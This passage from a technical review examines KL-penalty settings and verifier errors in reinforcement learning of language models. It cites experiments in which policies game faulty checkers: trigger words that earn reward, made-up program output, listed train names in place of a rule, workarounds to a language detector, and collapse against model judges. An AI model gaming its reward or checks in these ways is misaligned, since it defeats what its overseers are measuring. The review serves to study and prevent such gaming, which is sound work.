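The best total distance is then k times as large, and the best KL is k² times as large. Their calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, but this was the worst choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where the true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, so policies had overoptimized before the next round began, and fresh data could not repair them. Stopping near the peak of the true reward therefore matters even when a better reward model will follow.

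A peak at 200 nats in one setting does not predict where the peak will be in another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. At similar KL values, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, but models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters from the same family did not immediately collapse. A budget in nats may need to be remeasured for each model, even when the task and method stay the same.

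*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested five values of β, from 0.1 to 0.002, on story-writing policies. The policies were trained with an online version of DPO, in which a judging model compares fresh pairs of the policy's responses. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. The smallest β gave the best result, with a maximum gold rating of 1,122 on the Elo scale, against 357 for the largest. But the smoothed KL readings were only 0.89 for the smallest β and 0.06 for the largest. The policies had probably not drifted far enough for the gold rating to peak, so the results show that a penalty can be too strong but don't establish that a weak one is safe.

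The study also supports the distinction between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge trained a better policy from a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy than from a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

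These rankings depend on the gold model, which is itself a direct judge from the same model family. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from direct-judge training in 42, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint of a direct-judge run began with the same line. A learned gold model can therefore give high scores to responses with flaws that a reader would notice immediately. A trainer who uses one to estimate a and b should have people read some of the highest-scoring responses before accepting the resulting budget.

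## Training on checked maths and code answers with little or no penalty

A divergence budget protects against learned reward models that give wrong scores to unfamiliar responses. When an answer matcher or a test suite supplies the reward instead, developers often use a tiny KL coefficient β, and some remove the penalty altogether. This practice appears to pair a loose limit with a reliable reward. We need to know why developers chose it, and what happened when they varied β, to judge whether it supports tying the limit to reliability.

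### The case for removing the penalty

The argument for dropping the KL penalty when the reward is reliable comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and set β to zero throughout. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which a reward model was trained. A rule that compares an answer with a key has no training data, so they write that using rules means "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift". But rules can still do worse on unfamiliar responses. For example, answer matchers reject more correct answers from stronger models.

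*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty for a different reason. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length can end up far from the initial model, so "this restriction is not necessary". *DAPO* mentions reward hacking only to explain why it scores answers with a rule.

A penalty might hinder training for this reason, but drift could still be harmful. Large drift also isn't strictly necessary. With a pass-or-fail reward, the nearest policy that always passes has a KL of −ln(pass rate) from the reference, which is 4.6 nats for a prompt that the reference passes 1% of the time. Gradient training moves the policy less directly and also changes the length and style of responses, and the penalty applies to those changes too.

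*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also notes that a policy can move far from its reference over thousands of steps, but deals with this by replacing the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards without an imitation stage, was trained with a β of 0.001. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. Long reasoning can therefore develop under a small penalty when the reference is updated regularly.

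The remaining argument for dropping the penalty is that it saves compute and memory, because a reference model no longer has to score every sampled response. This saving is useful but doesn't depend on the quality of the reward. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter reference model takes up 64 gigabytes. But it needs no gradients or optimizer state, so it adds only about an eighth to the roughly 16 bytes per parameter that training with Adam typically uses. Trainers can also move it out of GPU memory when it is idle, as DeepSeek did.

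Neither of the papers that drop the penalty tests the effect of dropping it. Liu and colleagues set β to zero from the start. *DAPO* raises the AIME score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30% to 50% by adding five changes to GRPO one at a time, but removing the penalty is not among them. DeepSeek's run on the same base model, with a β of 0.001 and regular resets, scored 47%. This is well above *DAPO*'s starting score and just below its final one, so other parts of the training setup evidently matter a great deal.

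*DAPO* also made its reward more reliable. Because formula parsers make mistakes, it used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The final dataset has 17,000 problems. *DAPO* therefore combined training without a KL penalty with answers that were unusually easy to check.

### What developers reported

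Three other reports give their settings or describe how they chose them. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, trained general-purpose assistants on maths and on instructions that a program can check. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a long time on maths, code, science, puzzles and instructions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large model trained in a single stage on reasoning, agent and general tasks.

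| Report | Reward | β | Reference model | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 8B model | Rules, 10 points for a pass | 0.05 | Starting model | Chosen after sweeps, in which more drift usually lowered average scores |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | Rules for accuracy, plus a language-consistency score | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability |
| Liu and colleagues | Rules | 0 | None | No distribution shift to guard against, lower cost, possibly better results |
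| *DAPO* | Rules, +1 or −1 | 0 | None | Long reasoning moves far from the start |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Rules, with partial credit for some tasks | 0.0001 | Reset when progress stalled or reversed | Stability and varied output |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks, a reward model for general tasks | Varies, weak or zero for maths | Not replaced in the stated objective | Better performance |

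These values of β can't be compared directly because the papers scale rewards differently. *Tulu 3* gives a correct answer 10 points, so its β of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1. For its 70-billion-parameter model, *Tulu 3* lists β as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. *DeepSeek-R1* divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty relative to the raw reward, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* only subtracts the mean.

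Under the tilted-reference formula, all the stated values are tiny. At the 8-billion-parameter setting in *Tulu 3*, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e²⁰⁰. At a β of 0.001 and a reward of 1, the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰. The corrections calculated earlier for a verifier that accepts 95% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones ranged from 0.93β to 3.09β. None of them would visibly change the optimal policy here. If these penalties matter, it must be because they change the path that training takes.

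Setting β to zero leaves other limits on the policy in place. *DAPO* uses no reference penalty, but it clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 at each round of updates. The first stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used a small penalty with a clip ratio of 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before the clip has any effect. Comparing only their β values would therefore mislead readers about how tightly each constrained its policy.

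### Two cases in which limits varied with the feedback

The second reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* is the clearest case of a developer limiting training because of an unreliable reward. DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks with rules, and general prompts with a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts. It used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, citing their vulnerability to hacking and the resources needed to retrain them.

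This limit on training time is in effect a form of early stopping. The second stage kept most of the first stage's settings, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists a lower sampling temperature as the main change, so the second stage is not an example of a developer raising β for a less reliable reward. The evidence of hacking is also indirect. In one run, the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. The helpfulness model was not meant to measure programming, so the fall could reflect a loss of coding skill as well as responses that people would find less helpful.

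*DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the strength of the penalty by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in areas such as mathematics. This is what we would expect from a rule based on reliability, since maths had rule-based rewards and general tasks had a reward model that scored responses against a rubric for each prompt. But the paper justifies the setting by performance and does not link it to measured error rates, and maths differs from general tasks in many other ways.

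### Experiments that vary β

*Tulu 3* has the most detailed sweep of β. The researchers took a model already trained on preference pairs with DPO and trained it further with PPO, separately on GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. They tried β at 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 on each, and went down to 0.001 in further experiments on GSM8K. A run on GSM8K used about 100,000 responses, or 13 passes through its 7,473 training problems.

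Training improved the test score on the targeted task in all three settings. But on the two maths datasets, allowing more drift did not necessarily produce more correct answers in training. More drift also tended to harm performance on other tasks, and the average score across all the benchmarks usually dropped as β fell and the KL grew. In one set of runs, though, the average was highest at the largest KL.

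*Tulu 3* calls this drop overoptimization, but the drop doesn't show that the answer matcher was wrong, because a model can get better at maths while getting worse at other tasks. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other benchmarks. The released model scored 87.6%, up from 84.3% before this stage, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. A developer who cared only about GSM8K might have chosen a different β or checkpoint while using the same answer matcher.

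The starting model also affected how far training moved the model from its reference at a given β. A weaker starting model that had not yet been trained on preferences reached the same verified reward but moved further, because it had more to learn.

*Tulu 3* also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's. The verifier alone gave better results on GSM8K, and the combined reward made the average scores noisier. These results support using the more reliable reward by itself, but offer little evidence about how β should change when only the less reliable one is available. The researchers also ran PPO on a reward model alone, with β between 0.01 and 0.05, a range no higher than the one they used for the verifier. But passing the verifier was worth 10 points, and the two ranges can't be compared without knowing the spread of the reward model's scores.

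Shah and colleagues tested β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on maths problems graded by a rule-based matcher. Lower values gave higher accuracy in both of the setups that trained stably. The largest values would limit accuracy even with a perfect verifier. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 2.7, so a prompt that the reference solves half the time would reach 73%. At 0.05, the multiplier is nearly 500 million. These results are good evidence against a strong penalty on checked maths, but weaker evidence for removing the penalty, because the smallest positive value tested was still 50 times the β in *DeepSeek-R1*.

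Two studies compare a very small β with zero. One of them, *Scaling Up RL*, looked at *entropy*, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. With standard GRPO and no penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training, leaving the policy with a narrow set of responses to learn from. A β of 0.0001 reduced the problem, as did the looser upper clip from *DAPO* and an entropy bonus that switched on when needed. NVIDIA combined the small penalty with the looser clip. Because this comparison is about variety, it doesn't establish how much accuracy the penalty itself added.

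NVIDIA argues that removing the penalty suits base models, which have not yet learned to follow examples of reasoning. Its own starting model could already reason coherently, so its researchers saw more value in staying close to that model. But with a fixed reference, the KL term took up more and more of the loss and eventually hindered training. When the first run continued too long, the model's Codeforces score fell sharply. The researchers then replaced the reference with a more recent policy and restarted the optimizer at the same time. Training improved again, but the recovery can't be credited to the new reference alone.

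*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty easily led to collapse when a model was trained to answer spatial questions from visual input. A β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. The paper suggests that the cause may be specific to this kind of problem. It also describes reward hacking, in which the model earned the format reward while leaving out its observations. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses exploited it by adding extra tags. A small penalty may help stabilize training without stopping the policy from exploiting a reward rule.

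A penalty can also help when training uses old samples. Large systems often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so some responses come from a policy several updates out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle at three levels of delay, with β at 0.005. Two versions of the penalty kept training stable where training without one was unstable. The same rule checked the answers in every run, so differences in reward reliability don't explain the benefit.

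### Why the same β can act differently

Part of the difference comes from how trainers estimate the KL from sampled tokens, usually with one of three formulas. Write r for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's:

K1 = −ln r

K2 = ½ × (ln r)²

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

K1 is the plain log-ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, used K1, while *DeepSeekMath* used K3. K1 can be negative for a single token, whereas K3 never is. The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows how they compare:

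| | A | B | C | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Policy probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| K1 | −0.18 | −1.10 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| K2 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| K3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL of 0.35 nats, but K2 doesn't. The gradient also depends on whether the KL estimate is in the reward or the loss. When it is in the reward, the program subtracts it from the response's score as a fixed number. When it is in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate's formula but doesn't account for how changing the policy also changes which responses the policy samples.

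The next table gives the average push on each response's logit per unit of β. A positive push makes the response more likely. A and B are now less likely than under the reference, and C is more likely, so a correct penalty should raise the logits of A and B and lower that of C.

| Estimator and position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL penalty | +0.27 | +0.15 | −0.41 |
| K1 in the reward | +0.27 | +0.15 | −0.41 |
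| K2 in the loss | +0.27 | +0.15 | −0.41 |
| K3 in the loss | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | +0.17 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

In the last row, the penalty pushes B in the wrong direction. B is already too rare, but K3 is positive whether a probability rises or falls, so subtracting it from B's reward makes B rarer still, which increases K3 further. Shah and colleagues saw training collapse with K3 in the reward and attribute this to the gradient's bias and variance. This feedback may help explain the collapses.

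GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which makes the penalty act on a different divergence. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient then matches that of the KL with the reference model first, calculated token by token. In the example, this penalty lowers C about a quarter less than the true penalty would and raises B over a third more, so no single change to β would correct both.

*KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with learning from a teacher model, shows that K2 gives a biased estimate of the KL but an unbiased gradient when used in the loss. K3 has the opposite properties, so a trainer could use K2 in the loss and log K1 or K3 to measure drift.

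The K3 gradient may also explain how a β as small as 0.0001 can matter. Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 0.3 in the reference to 0.0001 in the policy. The reward's average effect on the token's logit is proportional to its current probability, so an advantage one unit below average lowers the logit by only about 0.0001 per unit of learning rate. K3 in the loss raises it by β × (0.3 − 0.0001), which is about 0.00003 when β is 0.0001, or about a third of the reward's effect. With a β of 0.001, K3's effect would be about three times the reward's. A tiny penalty can therefore have little effect on common tokens but still keep rare ones from disappearing.

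Individual tokens can be far from that average. If a token is 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference but is sampled anyway, K3 in the loss gives it a weight of 999. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that such weights produce noisy updates, which can build up and make training unstable. Its correction multiplies K3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. When those two policies nearly agree, the weight falls from 999 to ln 1,000, or 6.9. The corrected gradient is unbiased for the KL at each token, but it still leaves out how an early token affects drift later in the response.

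Calculating the ratio over a whole response can make the jumps far worse. If every token in a 200-token response is 5% less likely under the policy than under the reference, the ratio for the response is in the tens of thousands. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens over several passes rather than writing strictly from left to right. It estimated the KL for whole responses. K3 caused rare but extreme spikes that derailed training, K1 let the policy drift without control, and K2 remained stable. Shah and colleagues instead estimated the KL at each token, and their runs with K3 in the loss were stable.

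The choice of estimator also affects how well the trained model performs. Shah and colleagues compared the two stable setups, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, after training on MATH. They tested the models on two sets of maths problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, using three random seeds. K1 in the reward did better on every test. The table gives its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss.

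| Model | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

With the better gradient, Qwen gained more outside maths and Llama gained more within it, so the main benefit is not always protecting other skills. The improvements are large enough to matter when comparing developers' settings, since the same nominal β and answer checker produced noticeably different models.

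### How far these choices are evidence about reliability

Responses became much longer when training moved from chat to checked maths and code. *Tulu 3* limited them to 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write 32,768 tokens early in training and 65,536 later. Suppose the policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the KL penalty is subtracted from that reward with β at 0.05. A response of 1,000 tokens then drifts by 10 nats and loses 0.5 points, while one of 32,000 tokens drifts by 320 nats and loses 16, far more than the reward for a correct answer. Longer responses would therefore call for a smaller β even if the reward were no more reliable.

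*DeepSeek-R1* also notes that a penalty in the reward, where PPO usually puts it, can discourage long responses. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, which pulls individual tokens towards the reference model without directly lowering the reward for long responses. Some of the apparent freedom of recent training therefore comes from the choice of algorithm.

The aims differed as well. *Tulu 3* needed to improve maths without making a general assistant worse, and it used the largest β in the table, even after allowing for its larger reward. Liu and colleagues and *DAPO* started from base models and judged success mainly by maths scores, so drift from the starting model mattered less to them. All three used rules to check answers, so the type of reward can't explain why their penalties differed.

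To match β to reliability, a developer would also need to measure reliability for each kind of task. *Scaling Up RL* instead used one β for five kinds of task whose rewards differ considerably. For maths, it accepted an answer if either of two matchers did, which reduces false negatives at the risk of more false positives. For code, it gave credit for the fraction of tests passed, so a wrong program that passed 90% of them earned 0.9. A training run can succeed with these rewards and a single small penalty, but its success doesn't show which task would have benefited from a different β.

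These reports are good evidence that a strong penalty is unnecessary for many maths tasks with a rule-based checker and can reduce accuracy, but weak evidence that reliability is the reason. The best support for that explanation is that DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of *DeepSeek-R1*, within a single run, and gave reward hacking as the reason. Testing the general rule would require sweeping β for each of several verifiers with different measured error rates, while keeping the model, prompts, response length and KL estimator the same.

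## What training does with a verifier's mistakes

Controlled experiments are better evidence of how a verifier's errors affect training than developers' settings, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect. The experiments vary the errors and keep the model, the prompts and the amount of training fixed. Some researchers flip verdicts at random, others plant a loophole, and one experiment used the faults already present in a public test suite. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so they show how errors affect a policy with few other constraints.

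### Random flips

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs with no KL penalty (β = 0). The training set had 374 problems with three unit tests each, and the model wrote 16 responses per prompt. Each time a prompt came up, the test results for all 16 responses were either all inverted or all left unchanged, at random. The table gives each run's best validation score, averaged over three to six seeds. The score is roughly the percentage of tests passed, and the untrained model scored 48.7.

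| Share of groups flipped | J | Best score | Change from clean runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 90.0 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

Losses were small until J fell below about 0.4. There were only 90 validation problems, and the intervals cover variation between seeds but not the choice of problems. At a flip rate of 50%, the test results carry no information, yet the trained model still scored 11 points higher than the untrained one. Training also deducted 0.25 from any response without a code block and never flipped that deduction, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

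Flipping every reward in a group is a mild form of noise. It changes each reward r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If each group is flipped with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its noise-free value. Flipping rewards individually does more damage. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, a clean verifier gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the group. With a 10% chance of flipping each reward, 81% of such groups contain at least one flip. If only one is flipped, that response gets an advantage of nearly −4 although it is correct. This becomes more common as the policy improves, because more groups are entirely correct.

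The results fit this account. At a flip rate of 10%, inverting individual responses or individual test results lowered the scores of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flips shared across a group lowered them by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds.

The same paper's grid of unequal false positive and false negative rates can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn all passes into failures, and another decided whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these changes occurred, every response got the same test score and the group gave no training signal about correctness. If both occurred, the advantages changed sign. Swapping the two rates doesn't change how likely these outcomes are, so the differences between swapped settings reported earlier are chance variation.

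Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in maths. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of 57,000 problems, using PPO with no KL penalty. When they flipped the reward for a question, they flipped it for all four responses. With 40% of questions flipped, the score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, against 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, training failed. They show 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which cover at most 19,200 questions, so few questions can have come up twice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that recur every time the policy meets the same question.

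Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. MATH-500 accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the responses grew so long that the length limit cut them off. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce nearly the whole gain, the gain is weak evidence of how accurate a reward must be. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result in which random rewards raised a maths-specialized Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is PPO-style clipping, memorized test problems or the strength of the starting model.

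How much reward error training can tolerate also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues found Qwen2.5-3B about as robust as the 7B model, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a point in the Python experiment, but the error rate there went no higher than 10% for this model.

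Random flips did more harm in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where β was 0.01, but as explained earlier, the KL penalty is unlikely to account for most of that harm.

### Wrong answer keys

Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. It also rejects every correct response, so the false negative rate on that prompt is 100% and J can't be above zero. If the policy never writes the key's wrong answer, every response fails, J is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. If the policy does write it, J is negative and training reinforces the mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls the first case an inactive noisy label and the second an active one. J averaged over the dataset can be well above zero even when it is negative on some prompts.

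A wrong answer key therefore does the most damage when it matches the policy's usual mistake. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, in training sets of 2,048 problems. With up to 30% of keys replaced, test performance stayed close to that of the clean runs in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science even at 70%, but Llama's performance on those subjects deteriorated when 50% or more were replaced, as did Qwen's on graph problems. On maths, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level of corruption, which suggests that the model was fitting the wrong answers.

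*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion from similar errors. Every level of noise lowered accuracy, and the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since a loss of 1.5 points could easily be described as "close to clean". The study also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels it built from a model's mistakes were correct. Experiments that don't recheck such labels will overstate how much noise training can tolerate.

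One reason for the tolerance may be that different problems can be solved by the same methods. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* found that early in training, accuracy rose about equally on problems with correct and incorrect answer keys, and the problems with incorrect keys fell behind only later. What the policy learns from correct keys evidently carries over for a while to problems with incorrect ones.

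### Rejections that the policy learns to avoid

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of different verifier errors. They chose long sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers perfectly. They then added faults to the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four responses to each. Their published settings list no KL coefficient, and they used *DAPO*, a training algorithm whose original version has no KL penalty.

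The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

| What the faulty checker did | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected responses with a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
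| Rejected responses without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Persistent rejections did little lasting harm to Qwen. It first learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected, then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a clean checker. OLMo lost about 9 points when the checker required the LaTeX marker, and more when the checker rejected correct answers at random, so a delay in learning can still leave a model with a lower score when training stops.

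In a more extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English. The false negative rate began near 100%, so J began near zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repeated English words. The policies' accuracy improved after they learned these workarounds. Judged by its error rate before training, the checker would have seemed useless.

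A policy cannot always find a way around a verifier's persistent rejections. If the verifier rejects every response in some subject, the policy gets no reward there, and Egashira and colleagues note that training on that subject can at best leave performance unchanged. A developer who finds many false negatives should therefore check whether the policy can express the same answer in a form that passes.

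### False positives that the policy learns to trigger

The results in the last three rows of the table are much worse. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the truth, almost every response was passing by about step 50. The reward then no longer separated better responses from worse ones, so learning stalled. The "Certainly" run stalled for the same reason. Its model still solved 90% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91% for the clean run, but it had less incentive to get each attempt right.

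The "python" run collapsed because the trigger led the model to write a program, make up its output and give that as the answer, instead of doing its usual working. After "Certainly", by contrast, the model usually did the sum properly.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They score the untrained model's responses with a perfect checker, convert the scores to advantages as usual, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger. A negative value means that those responses are worse than average. They then trained one OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

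| Phrase | Share of untrained responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage but very different outcomes. The common one led the model to repeat its instructions without answering, while the rare one disappeared during training and the model finished about as accurate as with a clean checker. A likely reason is that correct solutions and the trigger phrase compete as ways of earning reward. Training reinforces frequent behaviour more often, so correct solutions can take over before a rare trigger becomes common. The phrases with positive conditional advantage became more frequent alongside correct solutions, whether they began common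 or rare, and accuracy levelled off early.

How accessible a trigger is depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word, which had ruined the other two models, did not harm it. With the "Certainly" fault, however, its accuracy levelled off well below the base model's.

How often the checker accepts the trigger matters as much. When it accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy began to fall, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the fault, and training was nearly as good as with a clean checker. Average reward explains much of this. A response that is always wrong but passes with probability p earns p on average, while an honest attempt earns the policy's success rate. Once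 that rate exceeds p, using the trigger lowers the average reward. A policy heading for 90% accuracy can therefore outgrow a trigger that works half the time, but one that always works never becomes the worse choice.

A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a worse result. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearly correct answers and changed it to accept errors on only one side of the correct value. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training against it gave a worse final result, especially for OLMo. The one-sided tolerance probably taught the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

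These outcomes held across three seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps showed the same pattern. Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

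#### A logic checker and two judging models

Planted keywords are artificial, but an ordinary checker can also be exploited. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that describe several trains, for instance by the colours of their cars, and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if every label is correct, so a response can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

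Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that renames the trains and cars before applying the response. A rule such as "a train with a red car goes east" still works, but a list of the old names does not. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, each using a different checker for the reward. Their report describes the default Olmo 3 training setup but doesn't give a KL coefficient. When the weaker checker provided the reward, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The weaker checker's score then kept rising while the stricter one's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the stricter checker provided the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

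The weaker checker is deterministic, needs no judgement and has no learned weights, so those properties do not make a reward safe to optimize. The comparison used one model and one kind of puzzle. Released models provide some further evidence. Olmo 3 32B took no such shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, took 13.

Training can fail faster when the verifier is a model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* replaced its unit tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass, again with β at zero. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best true score was 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 after about 40 steps and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's own scores rose. Each result comes from one seed. Gupta and Joshi describe a more severe case but don't give the penalty setting. Five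 of their ten runs against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed on maths problems, with the policies mostly settling on empty responses within about 170 steps. The other five did not collapse, so whether a policy finds a loophole can depend on chance.

### Faulty tests that training did not exploit

Planted faults show what can happen, but trainers need to know what the faults in real test suites do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this on MBPP, a public set of short Python problems. The study was *preregistered*, meaning that its main hypotheses and its criterion for success were fixed before the training data existed.

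The experiment had two arms. In the leaky arm, a program earned a reward if it passed the original MBPP tests, of which there are about three per problem. In the hardened arm, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The arms were otherwise identical, with 250 training problems, GRPO with eight responses per prompt, five seeds, 400 steps and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. β was zero in both arms, with no reference model. A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the larger set.

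The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened arm. On 292 problems that neither arm had trained on, scored with the larger sets of tests, the hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The study's preset limit for an acceptable loss was 1.5 points, and its upper bound of 0.75 was well within that. The faulty tests made training look much more successful than it was, but did not measurably make the model worse.

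That margin is generous, however, because neither arm improved much. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark, an average gain of about 2 points. The data do not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be over a third of that gain.

#### Predicting where the reward would leak

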